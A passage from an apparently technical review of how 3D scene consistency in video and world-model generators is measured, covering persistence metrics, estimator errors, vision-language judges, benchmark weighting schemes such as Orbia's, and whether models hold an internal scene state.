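Choi and colleagues therefore measure where objects are in space. They segment each object, use estimated depth in metres to place it in the scene, and compute how far it moved between leaving the view and returning. One score measures how often objects leave and return when they should, which detects the frame-locked and lost cases. For objects that do return, two more scores compare the movement with a reference. The first uses the true motion described in the prompt and is better at detecting frozen objects. The second uses the object's own motion before it left the view and is better at detecting impostors.

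The second reference assumes that objects carry on as before. A video in which a cyclist stops at a red light while out of view would lose points, although nothing is wrong with it. The correct state of an unseen object is clear only if its motion is predictable or the prompt specifies what happens. Otherwise many outcomes are acceptable, as with regions the input image does not show. Measurement errors also matter, since a 5° error in the estimated camera direction shifts the apparent position of a cyclist 20 m away by 1.7 m.

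Choi and colleagues developed these scores because existing benchmarks mostly follow a single object in the centre of the picture, and judges mainly rate whether a video looks plausible. WRBench, also from 2026, is among the benchmarks that test objects when they return to view. According to Lu and colleagues' comparison, it tests whether input objects are preserved and whether revisits are consistent, but not whether the output matches one 3D scene or drifts over the long term.

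Choi and colleagues propose a generator that avoids the problem rather than improving the model's memory. Along with the user's view, it generates a second, low-resolution 360° video of the surroundings. The cyclist leaves the user's view but stays visible in the panorama, and the model uses both videos when the cyclist comes back. Four sharp pictures cropped from the starting panorama supply the fine detail. Choi and colleagues report much better motion out of view than with earlier models. The method needs a starting panorama, which specifies surroundings that a model with only an ordinary photograph would have to invent. It can still lose an object hidden in the panorama, such as a child behind a parked van, so for such cases they add panoramas from other positions in the scene.

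## Checking the metrics and the judges

Almost every persistence score depends on other models, which estimate depth, camera pose, object outlines or object identity. Mistakes by these models can give a correct video a low score. They can also give a bad video a high score, because the models have learned what real places usually look like. For example, a depth network trained on ordinary rooms may predict a flat wall where the generator drew a bent one.

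One estimator's errors can affect several scores at once. Lu and colleagues use Depth Anything 3 for the camera poses, the depth maps and the Gaussian scenes, so a single bad pose can lower a video's scores for camera control, generated-content persistence and 3D self-consistency. A drop in all three scores is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the video than drops in three independent measurements would be.

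Their software processes a 22-second video in one pass, but it divides a minute-long video into overlapping pieces and then joins the estimates. Errors at the joins could explain part of the drop in persistence on long videos. Running real minute-long footage with revisits through the same software would show how large that part is.

### Scoring real photographs and copies

A correct answer should get a nearly perfect score. Long and colleagues checked this on EgoGenEval by submitting the real photograph of each target view as if a model had generated it. They also submitted three kinds of wrong answer. The overall score in the table is the average of the other two scores.

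| Output | Overall | Camera motion | Scene preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph of the target view | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Copy of the input photograph most like the target | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Copy of the starting photograph | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Photograph of a different scene | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

The practical ceiling is therefore 0.94. On average, GPT-Image-2 scores about halfway between a copy of the starting photograph and that ceiling, but it covers two thirds of the distance for camera motion and none of it for scene preservation.

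The photographs of different scenes scored better on camera motion than 11 of the 16 ranked models. No camera movement connects two different rooms, but the pose network returns an estimate for any pair of images. Long and colleagues took each photograph from an example with the requested direction and a movement of similar size, which probably improved their scores. A good motion score means little unless another metric shows that the output is still the same room.

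Even a perfect generator would probably score below 0.94. The motion score takes its distance scale from the real pair of views, so the length of the movement is automatically correct when the output is the real target photograph. In that case, the scene score also compares the photograph with itself. A correct image with slightly different textures would give the detector more chances to make a mistake, so a second photograph from almost the same position would be a more realistic check.

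*Orbia*'s leaderboard has no row for real footage. Its best surface-agreement score is 59.54 out of 100, but readers cannot tell whether real footage would score 95 or 70. An evaluator could easily find out in the simulated scenes by rendering the exact path that the models had to follow and scoring the result.

Deliberately damaged footage tests the middle of the scale, whereas real photographs and copies test only the ends. It can also reveal weaknesses that real footage does not. MEt3R, for example, ranked real videos first but did little better than chance on GeCo's warped clips of single objects.

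### Replacing the estimators

If a ranking depends on one network's quirks, replacing that network should change the ranking. Long and colleagues replaced the parts of EgoGenEval one at a time and compared the new rankings with the originals.

| Part replaced | Rank correlation with the original |
|---|---|
| Pose network (Depth Anything 3 to VGGT) | 0.943 |
| Depth network (Depth Anything 3 to VGGT) | 1.000 |
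| Detector thresholds, lower | 0.929 |
| Detector thresholds, higher | 0.976 |
| List of object labels | 0.976 |
| Object matcher (vision-language model to DINO features alone) | 0.857 |

The paper's main text describes these tests as covering all 18 models, but according to the appendix the pose test used six and the depth test eight. The main text also omits the weakest result, which came from replacing the matcher. On the there-and-back cycles, this lowered the correlation to 0.595, so the order of the models changed considerably. Long and colleagues have no hand-labelled matches, so they cannot say which matcher is more accurate, but a few hundred would settle the question.

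A stable ranking also does not show that the numbers are right, because two networks trained on similar images can make the same mistake and produce the same wrong order. COLMAP would be a more independent check of camera poses on clips where it works, because it solves for the geometry directly and was not trained on a dataset of rooms.

The choice of test scenes adds more uncertainty. When Long and colleagues repeatedly redrew the scenes at random, six of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking swapped or tied in at least 5% of the draws, though GPT-Image-2 stayed first in every draw. Each model produced only one output per step, so this analysis leaves out how much the output would vary if a user ran the same request twice.

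### Comparing scores with human rankings

For EgoGenEval, three trained annotators ranked outputs from six models on 340 steps, without knowing which model made which image. They ranked the outputs separately on camera motion and scene preservation. The rank correlation with the automatic scores was 0.943 for both and for the overall score.

With six models, 0.943 means that one neighbouring pair swapped places. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models,

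$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.943.$$

The overall score ranks the six models in the same order as the human judges, except that it swaps the two weakest, BAGEL and OmniGen2. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways, and only six of those match the human order at least this closely. They are the identical order and the five that swap one neighbouring pair. Including the six orders that disagree equally strongly gives 12 in 720, the reported probability of 0.0167, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the agreement.

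But the result doesn't show that the score measures geometry. The six models' overall scores range widely, from 0.44 to 0.66, which means many measures could put them in roughly the right order. CLIP-IQA, which rates only how good an image looks, ranked 13 of the 15 pairs of models as people did, compared with 14 for EgoGenEval's overall score. The correlation of 0.943 also comes from only six models. A standard approximation gives it a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.99, assuming the six are a random sample.

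*Orbia*'s human study had 20 raters and 90 cases, but it also covered only six models. Lu and colleagues showed the raters the input, the requested path and clips of the revisits. For the six main scores, the correlations between the human ratings and the automatic results ranged from 0.859 to 0.921 and were highest for temporal stability. More cases and raters make each model's average more reliable, but each correlation is still calculated across six models.

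EgoGenEval is unusual in also reporting whether its scores are right about particular images, which none of the figures above show. Within single steps, the scores' average rank correlation with human judgments was only 0.35 for camera motion and 0.33 for scene preservation. When people preferred one of two outputs, the scores agreed with them about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

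Both results can be true because averaging removes random errors. If a score matches people's choices in 64% of single comparisons and its errors are independent, the majority result over 100 comparisons will match theirs more than 99% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove a systematic error, such as a pose network always registering one model's blur as camera movement.

Part of the disagreement on single images comes from the annotators. When three more people ranked 102 of the steps, the reliability of a single annotator was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the reliability of the three annotators' average was above 0.8. R2M-Bench's results suggested that people may also be lenient towards slow videos, so their rankings are not a perfect reference.

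The scene preservation score is not clearly better than much simpler measures for filtering out individual bad images. Its correlation with human rankings of scene preservation was 0.33, compared with 0.36 for PSNR against the real target, and the difference was within the margin of error.

### Can a judge find the object that doesn't fit?

Vision-language judges are cheaper than human raters and can answer questions in plain words. To test whether they notice impossible geometry, Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, made pairs of views in which exactly one object is wrong. They started from three views of a realistic computer-rendered room and chose an object visible in all of them, such as a chair:

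1. They erased the chair from the second view and filled the hole with an inpainting program.
2. They cut the same chair out of the third view, where the camera sees it from another side.
3. They pasted this chair into the hole, at the original position and size.

The pair then consists of the first view and the altered second view. The chair has the right texture and position, but it faces a direction that would be impossible if the room were static. Letters mark between 5 and 26 objects in the first view, and the judge has to name the one that doesn't fit.

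On 615 hand-checked pairs, people were right 84.8% of the time. The best model, GPT-5, was right 34.2% of the time, and random guessing would give 7.9%. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 30.2% at its highest reasoning setting. Combining all the models' votes gave 35.0%, hardly better than GPT-5 alone.

The models might have relied on traces of the pasting instead of wrong geometry, so Khangaonkar and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they erased the object and pasted the same, correct image of it back in. In the other, they left the second view unchanged. Neither control contains a wrong object, so an answer counts as correct if it picks the object that they altered in the real test.

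| Model | Object from the wrong angle | Same object pasted back | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.2% | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.6% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 24.7% | 19.5% | 20.7% |

Traces of pasting made almost no difference. But all four models chose the target more often than chance even when nothing was wrong, perhaps because the targets always fill 5% to 10% of the image, which makes them easy to guess. The wrong geometry itself added about 20 points for GPT-5 and only 6 for Qwen3-VL 8B, so the two models differ much more than their headline scores suggest.

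A judge's mistakes also depend on which objects are in the room. Qwen3-VL 8B detected 67% of the misplaced lamps but none of the misplaced tables or floor mats. Such a judge could rank two generators differently just because the test rooms had different furniture.

Training on pairs made in the same way raised Qwen3-VL 4B's score from 24.7% to 69.2% on rooms it had not trained on. A judge trained this way would still need to be tested on errors that generators actually make, because every training pair contains the same kind of fault. The results for untrained models may be out of date, since those models were released in 2025.

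The study also tried a common way of scoring videos, which is to ask a model whether a video shows what a caption describes and use the probability of "yes" as the score. GPT-4o scored the correct pair higher than the altered pair 50.1% of the time, which is about chance, partly because both pairs match the caption. Even so, a benchmark that used such a score for 3D consistency would not be measuring 3D consistency.

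### Contradictions and hidden regions

*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder decision with newer models. It takes two photographs of a real place and uses an image generator to add an object or a visual fault to one. The judge has to say whether the two pictures could show the same scene.

The correct answer depends on whether the other camera could see the edit. Suppose the edit adds a vase to a table in one picture. The pictures contradict each other if the other camera has a clear view of the table but shows no vase, and they are compatible if a cabinet blocks its view of the vase. Each kind makes up half of the 300 pairs, so a judge that always answers "no" because it detects the edit gets 50%, as does one that always answers "yes".

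Twelve models scored between 47.0% and 55.7%, with GPT-5.5 at 54.3% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 49.0%. Two of the open models answered "yes" every time. With 300 pairs, guessing would usually give between 44% and 56%, so no model clearly did better than chance.

The same models did well on other questions about two views. When asked which of two objects was closer to a third, GPT-5.5 was right 92.7% of the time. Accuracy on counting was in between. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly in 81.5% of cases when both pictures showed the same objects, where counting the objects in one picture is enough. It was right in only 50.0% of cases when each picture showed some objects that the other didn't, where the model has to work out which objects appear twice.

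A weak judge makes differences between generators look much smaller than they are. Let $\pi$ be the share of a generator's videos that are inconsistent, $s$ the share of those that the judge rejects, and $f$ the share of consistent videos that it wrongly rejects. The share it rejects in total is

$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

On a balanced test, $s - f$ equals twice the accuracy minus one, which is 0.114 for the best model in *OneScene-Bench*. If that model judged two generators, one that fails in 40% of its videos and another that fails in 20%, its rejection rates for them would differ by only 2.3 percentage points. An evaluator would need nearly 4,000 videos from each generator for that difference to be twice its standard error. For a judge that always answers "yes", $s$ and $f$ are both zero, so it would reject no videos from either generator,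 however many were tested.

These figures apply to a single altered object. Judges would probably do much better at noticing that a living room has become a church, so an evaluator should measure $s$ and $f$ on the kinds of failure that matter for the application.

### Combining judges with geometry

Judges can assess things that depth and pose metrics cannot. A geometric test can confirm that something of the right shape is on the plate, but a judge can tell that it should have melted by now. A judge can also recognise the same sofa from behind, even when its outline has changed, and check content that has no reference image. Geometric methods are better at measuring. In the SpatialEdit experiment, ranking views by their distance from the correct one was far more accurate with estimated camera poses than with GPT-4.1. Judges are also likely to miss a table that moves by 10 cm between visits,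 which a depth comparison can detect if its own error is small enough.

*OneScene-Bench* suggests a way to divide the work between software and the judge. The models failed when they had to decide whether the other camera should see the edited place, which software can calculate from depth and camera poses. The software could find the table in both views, confirm that nothing blocks it, and crop the two regions. The judge would then only have to decide whether the crops show the same object in the right condition.

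This arrangement still depends on the pose estimate, because a wrong pose would crop the wrong part of the room. An evaluator could check for this error by including real pairs of views and pairs with a known fault, such as those Khangaonkar and colleagues made. Their pasted-back objects would also be useful, since a good test should reject the chair shown from the wrong angle and accept the one they erased and restored.

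## How visual quality and scene consistency diverge in current models

A single good view cannot show that a scene persists. Visual quality and scene consistency were also only weakly linked in the 2026 benchmarks that scored both, so a developer cannot reliably pick the model that best keeps its scenes consistent by looking at a few frames.

### What a quality score measures

*Orbia* scores visual quality by averaging five measures. Two networks rate single frames, one for beauty and one for technical faults such as blur. A third network, HPSv3, predicts how much people would like a frame. The fourth measure rewards colours that change little from frame to frame, so a frozen video would get the maximum score on it. The fifth rewards motion that looks smooth. None of the five compares a surface with an earlier view of the same surface.

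The five measures count equally, but HPSv3 has the most influence on the ranking because the models differ most on it. Their HPSv3 scores run from 18.5 to 69.5, while all 27 models score between 97.0 and 99.4 for smooth motion. "Visual quality" here therefore mostly means how much people would probably like the frames.

### Quality and consistency

Lu and colleagues compared each model's visual quality with the average of its scores for input preservation, generated-content persistence and 3D self-consistency. The rank correlation was 0.33 for the 19 world models and 0.21 for the eight text- and image-to-video models. Neither correlation is reliably different from zero, which would require about 0.46 with 19 models and 0.74 with eight.

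The 0.33 also depends heavily on a few models. Recalculated from the published scores, it rises to 0.46 without Gen3C and falls to 0.12 without Astra and ABot-World, the two models with the worst visual quality.

The table shows how six of the world models rank among the 19.

| World model | Visual quality | Camera control | Input preservation | Generated-content persistence | 3D self-consistency |
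|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVOKE | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| DreamX-World | 4 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 11 | 16 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Lyra2 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Gen3C | 17 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

LingBot-World v2 produces better-looking frames than Gen3C but is worse on all three kinds of consistency. EVOKE shows that a model can do well on both visual quality and consistency.

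LingBot-World v2's detailed frames are harder to reconstruct, which may explain part of its low rank for 3D self-consistency. But it also ranked only 12th for how well depth agrees between nearby frames, which fine texture should affect much less.

Among the text- and image-to-video models, visual quality and input preservation had a correlation of −0.62 in short videos. Seedance 2.5 preserved the input best but ranked seventh of eight for visual quality. However, the eight quality scores fall within 2.6 points, so small changes in the measures could change the ranking.

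Long and colleagues found a similarly weak link between visual quality and scene preservation across 14 image generators and editors. The correlation was 0.292, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.31). HiDream-O1 had the lowest visual quality of the 16 ranked models but the third-best scene preservation.

They give Step1X-Edit as their most striking example because its images came closest to the target photographs even though the camera hardly moved. But closeness to a photograph is different from visual quality, on which Step1X-Edit ranked only 13th of 16.

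### Quality and camera control

The link between visual quality and camera control varies across groups of models. The table includes results from *WanderBench* (2026), in which a model receives a recorded video and must show the same events from a moving camera.

| Models | Correlation of quality with control |
|---|---|
| 14 image generators and editors, EgoGenEval | 0.58 |
| 19 world models, *Orbia*, short videos | 0.08 |
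| 19 world models, *Orbia*, long videos | 0.30 |
| 8 text- and image-to-video models, *Orbia*, short videos | −0.43 |
| 8 text- and image-to-video models, *Orbia*, long videos | −0.26 |
| 8 video-conditioned models, *WanderBench*, short clips | −0.52 |

The last figure is calculated from the published scores. Only the first figure is reliably different from zero, perhaps because a few strong general models, such as GPT-Image-2, are good at both tasks. For video, visual quality predicts camera control poorly at best. In *WanderBench*, WorldForge v2 had the highest visual quality on short clips, 85.8 out of 100, but scored only 44.8 for camera control. UniWorld-View had the best control, 85.1, and the lowest quality, 68.7. Ranking these models by quality alone would therefore favour the ones that move the camera less.

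Three of the eight models could process every clip length in the benchmark. Their average quality was 6.9 points lower on the hardest clips, which last 15 to 25 seconds, than on the easiest, which last 3 to 8 seconds. Camera control fell by 23.5 points, and faithfulness to the recorded events and their timing fell by 27.0. The hardest clips also contain faster motion and more complicated lighting, so length is only one possible cause of these declines.

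### A consistent scene along the wrong path

Camera control and 3D self-consistency are also nearly unrelated. Across the world models in *Orbia*, their rank correlation was 0.09 in short videos and −0.04 in long ones. Lyra2 ranked first in camera control but seventh in 3D self-consistency, while HY-WorldPlay ranked 16th in camera control but first in 3D self-consistency.

Suppose a user asks the camera to slide 1 m to the right, and the generator turns it 27° to the right instead. Every frame can still be a correct view of one room:

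$$x_i = \mathrm{render}(S, c_i), \qquad c_i \neq c_i^*,$$

where $c_i$ is the camera pose in frame $i$ and $c_i^*$ is the requested pose. The test of 3D self-consistency estimates $c_i$ from the video and never uses $c_i^*$, so the clip passes. The control test compares the two, so the clip fails.

With a focal length of 640 pixels, the requested sideways move would shift an armchair 2 m away by 320 pixels and a wall 8 m away by 80. The turn shifts both by about 326 pixels if they start near the centre of the picture. These shifts are correct for a turning camera, so the geometry contains no error even though the camera made the wrong movement. Lu and colleagues found that Genie 3 turned the camera in several videos when asked to move it sideways.

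The control score is lenient about distance because it rescales the whole estimated path to fit the requested one before measuring the position error. A camera that follows the right path at half size therefore loses no points for position. EgoGenEval would detect this error.

A correlation near zero could also come from two opposite effects that cancel out. Better models may be better at both tasks, but a model that follows the requested path also moves its camera more, which gives the consistency test harder pairs of views. An evaluator could separate these effects by comparing only pairs of frames with similar amounts of camera movement between them.

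Control correlated more closely with input preservation, at 0.63 in short videos and 0.32 in long ones. This is probably because the input-preservation test checks the scene at particular moments, and a camera in the wrong place at those moments shows the wrong surfaces.

### What happens over a minute

Lu and colleagues also scored the videos in five-second windows. They assessed quality with the three single-frame measures, and local geometry by how well depth, features and regional scale agreed between frames up to two seconds apart.

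Over the course of a minute, the text- and image-to-video models lost an average of 7.13 points in local geometry and 2.08 in visual quality. Geometry scores fell more than quality scores in seven of the eight models. Wan 2.7 lost 16.26 points in geometry and 3.11 in quality. Cosmos3-Super's quality score rose slightly, while its geometry score fell by 5.34 points.

Frames at the end of such a video look almost as good as those at the start, but geometric consistency falls. The measured fall doesn't include slow drift over the whole minute, which comparisons of nearby frames miss.

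The declines in quality and geometry are more similar relative to the gap between the best and worst models than they are in raw points. Across the eight models, that gap in average window score is 4.3 points for quality and 11.9 for geometry. The loss over a minute is about half the gap for quality and 60% of it for geometry.

Control fell the most. In Seedance 2.5, Kling 3.0 and Cosmos3-Super, it dropped by an average of 23.25 points between the first and last windows, almost as much as in the leading world models.

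### How the weights decide the winner

SolarWM-H3 ranks first of the 27 models in *Orbia*, with 76.32 out of 100. Lyra2 follows with 74.77, EVOKE with 72.70, Echo-WM with 72.24 and Gen3C with 71.95. Seedance 2.5 is the highest-scoring text- and image-to-video model, with 67.44, and Genie 3 scores 66.72.

No model leads all six parts of the score. Among world models, Lyra2 is best at control, EVOKE at visual quality, Gen3C at input preservation and HY-WorldPlay at 3D self-consistency. SolarWM-H3 is best at generated-content persistence and temporal stability. Temporal stability measures how well a model maintains quality, control and local geometry over the windows.

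The overall score is

$$S = 0.25\,C + 0.25\,Q + 0.10\,(I + G + D) + 0.20\,T,$$

where $C$ is control, $Q$ visual quality, $I$ input preservation, $G$ generated-content persistence, $D$ 3D self-consistency and $T$ temporal stability. The three kinds of consistency together make up only 30% of the score, which is surprisingly little for a benchmark of 3D consistency.

Control and quality have equal weight in the overall score, but control affects it more because world models' scores vary more in control. They range from 28 to 82 in control and from 61 to 76 in quality, so control can change a model's overall score by up to 13.3 points and quality by up to 3.8.

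The next table applies other weights to the published scores of all 27 models.

| What counts | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | SolarWM-H3 (76.3) | Lyra2 (74.8) | EVOKE (72.7) |
| All six parts equally | SolarWM-H3 (74.5) | Lyra2 (72.6) | EVOKE (71.6) |
| The three kinds of consistency only | Seedance 2.5 (71.0) | Cosmos3-Super (70.1) | SolarWM-H3 (69.5) |
| Visual quality only | Cosmos3-Super (79.0) | MiniMax-H3 (78.1) | LTX2.5 (78.0) |
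| Control and input preservation equally | Gen3C (75.4) | Lyra2 (75.2) | SolarWM-H3 (74.6) |

Seedance 2.5 moves from seventh place to first if only consistency counts. But a user who needs to steer would still be better off with SolarWM-H3, which overtakes Seedance 2.5 in a combined score of control and average consistency once control has a weight of about 4%.

The last row would suit someone who wants to turn a photograph of a flat into a virtual tour, where the camera has to follow the visitor's directions and the flat has to keep matching the photograph. Gen3C narrowly ranks first here, even though its frames are among the least attractive.

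An average can also give very different models the same score. In EgoGenEval, GPT-Image-2 and HY-WorldMirror-2.0 both score 0.66 overall. GPT-Image-2 scores 0.72 for camera motion and 0.60 for scene preservation, while HY-WorldMirror-2.0 scores 0.85 and 0.48 on the same two measures. GPT-Image-2 would rank higher if scene preservation counted twice as much as camera motion, and HY-WorldMirror-2.0 would if the weights were reversed. Evaluators should therefore publish the separate scores, and users should choose their weights before looking at the ranking.

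### When a generated view becomes evidence

An inconsistent view does more harm when someone relies on it to learn about a real place. SpatialASM is one of several systems that give generated views to vision-language models to help them answer spatial questions. If the generator moves a chair, the model may give a wrong answer about where the chair is.

*Thinking with Novel Views*, from May 2026, tests this on 695 questions about single photographs, such as which way a person is facing or which of two objects is nearer. A vision-language model is given the question and specifies a camera movement. An image generator draws the new view, and the vision-language model answers using both the original photograph and the new view. The results below are with GPT-5 as the vision-language model.

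| Source of the extra view | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 68.6% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.9% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 71.7% |
| CamCraft | 72.9% |

Views from CamCraft, which was trained specifically to follow camera movements, helped the most. GPT-5 did slightly worse with views from Qwen-Image-Edit than with no extra view. These differences are small, since the loss of 1.8 points is about 13 questions and the best gain is about 17 questions.

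With GPT-Image-1, the researchers attributed 60.8% of the wrong answers to bad generation (wrong geometry, visual artifacts and missing objects), 24.9% to a wrong camera instruction and 14.3% to the vision-language model's own reasoning. Bad views therefore accompanied about 120 of the 197 wrong answers, but they may not have caused all of them, because GPT-5 gave about 206 wrong answers without any generated view. Counting the questions that GPT-5 answered correctly from the photograph alone but incorrectly with the generated view would measure the harm directly.

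The researchers then let the vision-language model inspect each view and request a better one. Bad generation accounted for 71.1% of the 142 errors that remained. They compare these 142 errors with 188 before the inspection step and conclude that the step removed most of the wrong instructions. But 188 errors match GPT-5's score with CamCraft, and 142 match the score of a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison therefore seems to include a change of model, which may explain some of the improvement.

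Whether a generated view helps also depends on the model that uses it. *Thinking with Imagination* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) required vision-language models to use generated views before answering. On the MindCube benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 36.8% to 27.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 70.5% to 72.7%.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the image model Bagel to generate more consistent views. On another benchmark, MMSI-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.1% without generated views, 45.8% with views from the original Bagel, and 49.5% with views from the trained version. They attribute the gain to better consistency, but their intermediate results don't fit this explanation well. An earlier version of the trained generator was already about as consistent as the final one, yet Gemini 3 Flash scored only 46.3% with its views.

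Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Representing the Unseen*, asked GPT-6.1-sol 622 questions about what someone would see after walking a given route from the place in a photograph. The model answered 57.2% correctly from the photograph alone, 66.1% when also given the true view from the end of the route, and 54.7% when given a generated view instead. Including the true view helps separate the generator's errors from GPT-6.1-sol's own. Accuracy was 11.4 points lower with the generated view than with the true one, and slightly lower than with no extra view.

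Some errors remained even with the true view. On questions about which object was farthest away, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 58.2% with the true view and to 53.1% with the generated view.

Generated views did help on 300 questions that came with two or three overlapping photographs of the same place. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.0% with a generated view, and to 75.7% with the true one. Zhao and colleagues used a different generator for these questions, but the extra photographs probably helped too, because they left less of the scene to invent. The walking routes often lead into another room, where even a generator with perfect 3D consistency would have to guess what is there. If it puts a sofa where the real room has a table, the answer about the real room will be wrong even if the sofa is shown correctly from every side.

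## What the scores say about a scene state inside the model

A benchmark scores a video, but very different internal processes can produce the same video. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) distinguishes between the world, a camera's video of it, and the representation a model builds from the information it has. That representation may be incomplete or wrong. A general video model may also build it from a whole sequence at once instead of updating it over time.

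To hold a scene state, a generator must keep information about a surface while the surface is out of view, and its later frames must depend on that information. The information could be stored as old frames, a point cloud or a pattern of activations.

### Rival explanations for the same result

Suppose a red mug is in view, a cereal box then hides it, and the mug reappears blue. The model may never have stored the colour, may have lost it while the mug was hidden, or may have kept it but not used it when drawing the frame. If the mug reappears red, the model may have kept the scene, but it may also have copied a recent frame or been given an easy camera path.

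Researchers can look for the colour with a probe, a small network trained to read a fact from another network's activations. The table gives a test for each explanation.

| Mug returns | Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| blue | Never stored | A probe cannot read the colour even just after the box hides the mug |
| blue | Stored, then lost | A probe reads the colour at first but not later |
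| blue | Kept, but not used | A probe still reads red while the model draws blue |
| red | Held scene | The colour survives a long absence and a return from a new side, and a blue mug returns blue |
| red | Copied recent frame | The colour changes once the frames that showed the mug leave the model's context |
| red | Easy path | The colour changes on a route that hides the mug completely, or a blue mug also returns red |

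A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form the probe cannot read. Even if a probe succeeds, that does not show that the generator uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations, for example from encoding a red mug to encoding a blue one, and see whether the mug in the output changes.

There is also no sharp boundary between copying earlier frames and holding a scene. For example, a model that finds an old frame and uses it to redraw a mug correctly from another side has used that frame as a record of the scene.

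Another test needs no access to the activations. The evaluator gives the model two histories, $h$ and $h'$, that end in the same frames but differ in a fact that is now hidden. If the model has kept nothing about that fact, then

$$p(x_{\text{return}} \mid h) = p(x_{\text{return}} \mid h').$$

*State World Models* (2026) illustrates this with a locked chest. In one history the player has the key and in the other they don't, but the video model opens the chest both times. When a separate program tracks the key and works out the result, the same model correctly draws the chest open or locked. The model could therefore draw both outcomes, but on its own, whether the player had the key didn't affect which one it drew. This is a single example, so it shows how the test works but not how often models fail it.

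### Storing geometry outside the network

Some world models keep a record of the scene that an evaluator can inspect. Gen3C, for example, keeps a 3D cache. Renderings of this cache have the right parallax but contain holes where no earlier frame showed a surface. The video model uses the renderings as a guide to generate the final frames, filling the holes as it does so.

EVOKE similarly adds the geometry it has observed to a "world state bank" outside the network and renders the bank from the current camera pose. Lyra2 uses geometry more like an index. It keeps the geometry of each past frame, uses it to find frames that show the surfaces now coming into view, and computes where those surfaces belong in the new frame.

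An external store makes failures easier to explain. If a red mug returns blue in a system like Gen3C, the evaluator can check its colour in the cache. The system recorded the colour wrongly if the cached mug is blue, but the generator overrode the cache if it is red. The evaluator can also recolour the cached mug. If the video follows the change, the returning mug's colour comes from the cache rather than the network's own memory.

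Lu and colleagues suggest that explicit geometry may help explain the strong results of Lyra2, EVOKE and Gen3C in *Orbia*, although the leading model, SolarWM-H3, doesn't use it, and Voyager scores poorly despite using it. Averages calculated from the published scores give a fuller comparison, but they exclude Genie 3 and Happy Oyster, whose designs are unconfirmed.

| Average score | Seven models with explicit geometry | Ten models without |
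|---|---|---|
| Camera control | 64.2 | 52.3 |
| Input preservation | 67.4 | 63.1 |
| Generated-content persistence | 60.9 | 56.1 |
| 3D self-consistency | 59.0 | 60.2 |

The largest difference is in camera control, which makes sense because a rendering from the requested pose shows the generator where everything should appear. The difference in persistence is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The models also differ in size, training data and base model, so a fair test would run one generator with and without its store.

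Systems without stored geometry still need memory, and papers use conflicting names for it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) calls a managed collection of past frames an implicit state, and counts both learned summaries and 3D memories as explicit. *WorldCrafter* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a learned summary implicit. It is clearer to say whether a system stores frames, a learned summary or geometry.

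WorldCrafter stores past frames and turns a selection of them into a learned summary. An encoder combines the selected frames with their camera poses, and a second module extracts what is relevant to the upcoming camera path. The generator never receives a depth map or point cloud. In the developers' test of 725 videos, the views WorldCrafter generated when the camera returned to a place matched those from the first visit with a PSNR of 18.0 decibels, compared with 14.1 for Lyra2 and 12.3 for EVOKE. WorldCrafter also controlled the camera more accurately, which by itself makes the two visits easier to match.

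*Autoregressive View Model* (Zhou, Rota Bulo and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that also works without an explicit 3D scene. The model retrieves past views by camera pose, and it scored best on five of six measures of long revisits in the researchers' own comparison.

These results suggest that a system can accurately reproduce places it has shown before without storing their geometry. But both systems record the camera position for each past view and use those positions to choose what the generator receives, so the results don't show that the network keeps track of the scene by itself. WorldCrafter's encoder also started from a network trained to render scenes from new viewpoints, so it had already learned a good deal about 3D structure.

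### Does a model merge several photographs into one scene?

A model that holds a scene state should be able to combine several photographs of a room. When models were given four photographs, 62.2% of their outputs most resembled an extra view. Long and colleagues conclude from this that current models imitate the extra views instead of merging them.

That percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the most similar photograph were picked at random, it would be an extra view 75% of the time, because three of the four photographs are extra views. EgoGenEval also selects extra views that help to reconstruct the target, so even a correct output may look most like one of them. Measuring the real target photographs in the same way would show how much resemblance to expect.

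In the controlled comparison, which is better evidence, the preservation score for the same 440 objects fell from 0.584 with one photograph to 0.549 with four. A model that merged the photographs properly should preserve those objects at least as well with four. Outputs that most resembled an extra view also scored 0.064 lower on preservation (95% interval 0.009 to 0.119).

The models therefore make poor use of the added views, but the cause is unclear. A model might fail to combine the views into one scene, or it might build the scene and then place the camera too close to one of the extra viewpoints. Giving it the exact target pose would help distinguish these explanations.

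### Is the training objective to blame?

Long and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-Image-Edit on 108,213 pairs of neighbouring views from scenes outside the benchmark. For each pair, the model received a real starting view and a camera instruction, and learned to produce the next real view. It never continued from its own output during training.

| Training updates | Camera motion | Scene preservation |
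|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.470 | 0.520 |
| 4,000 | 0.659 | 0.535 |
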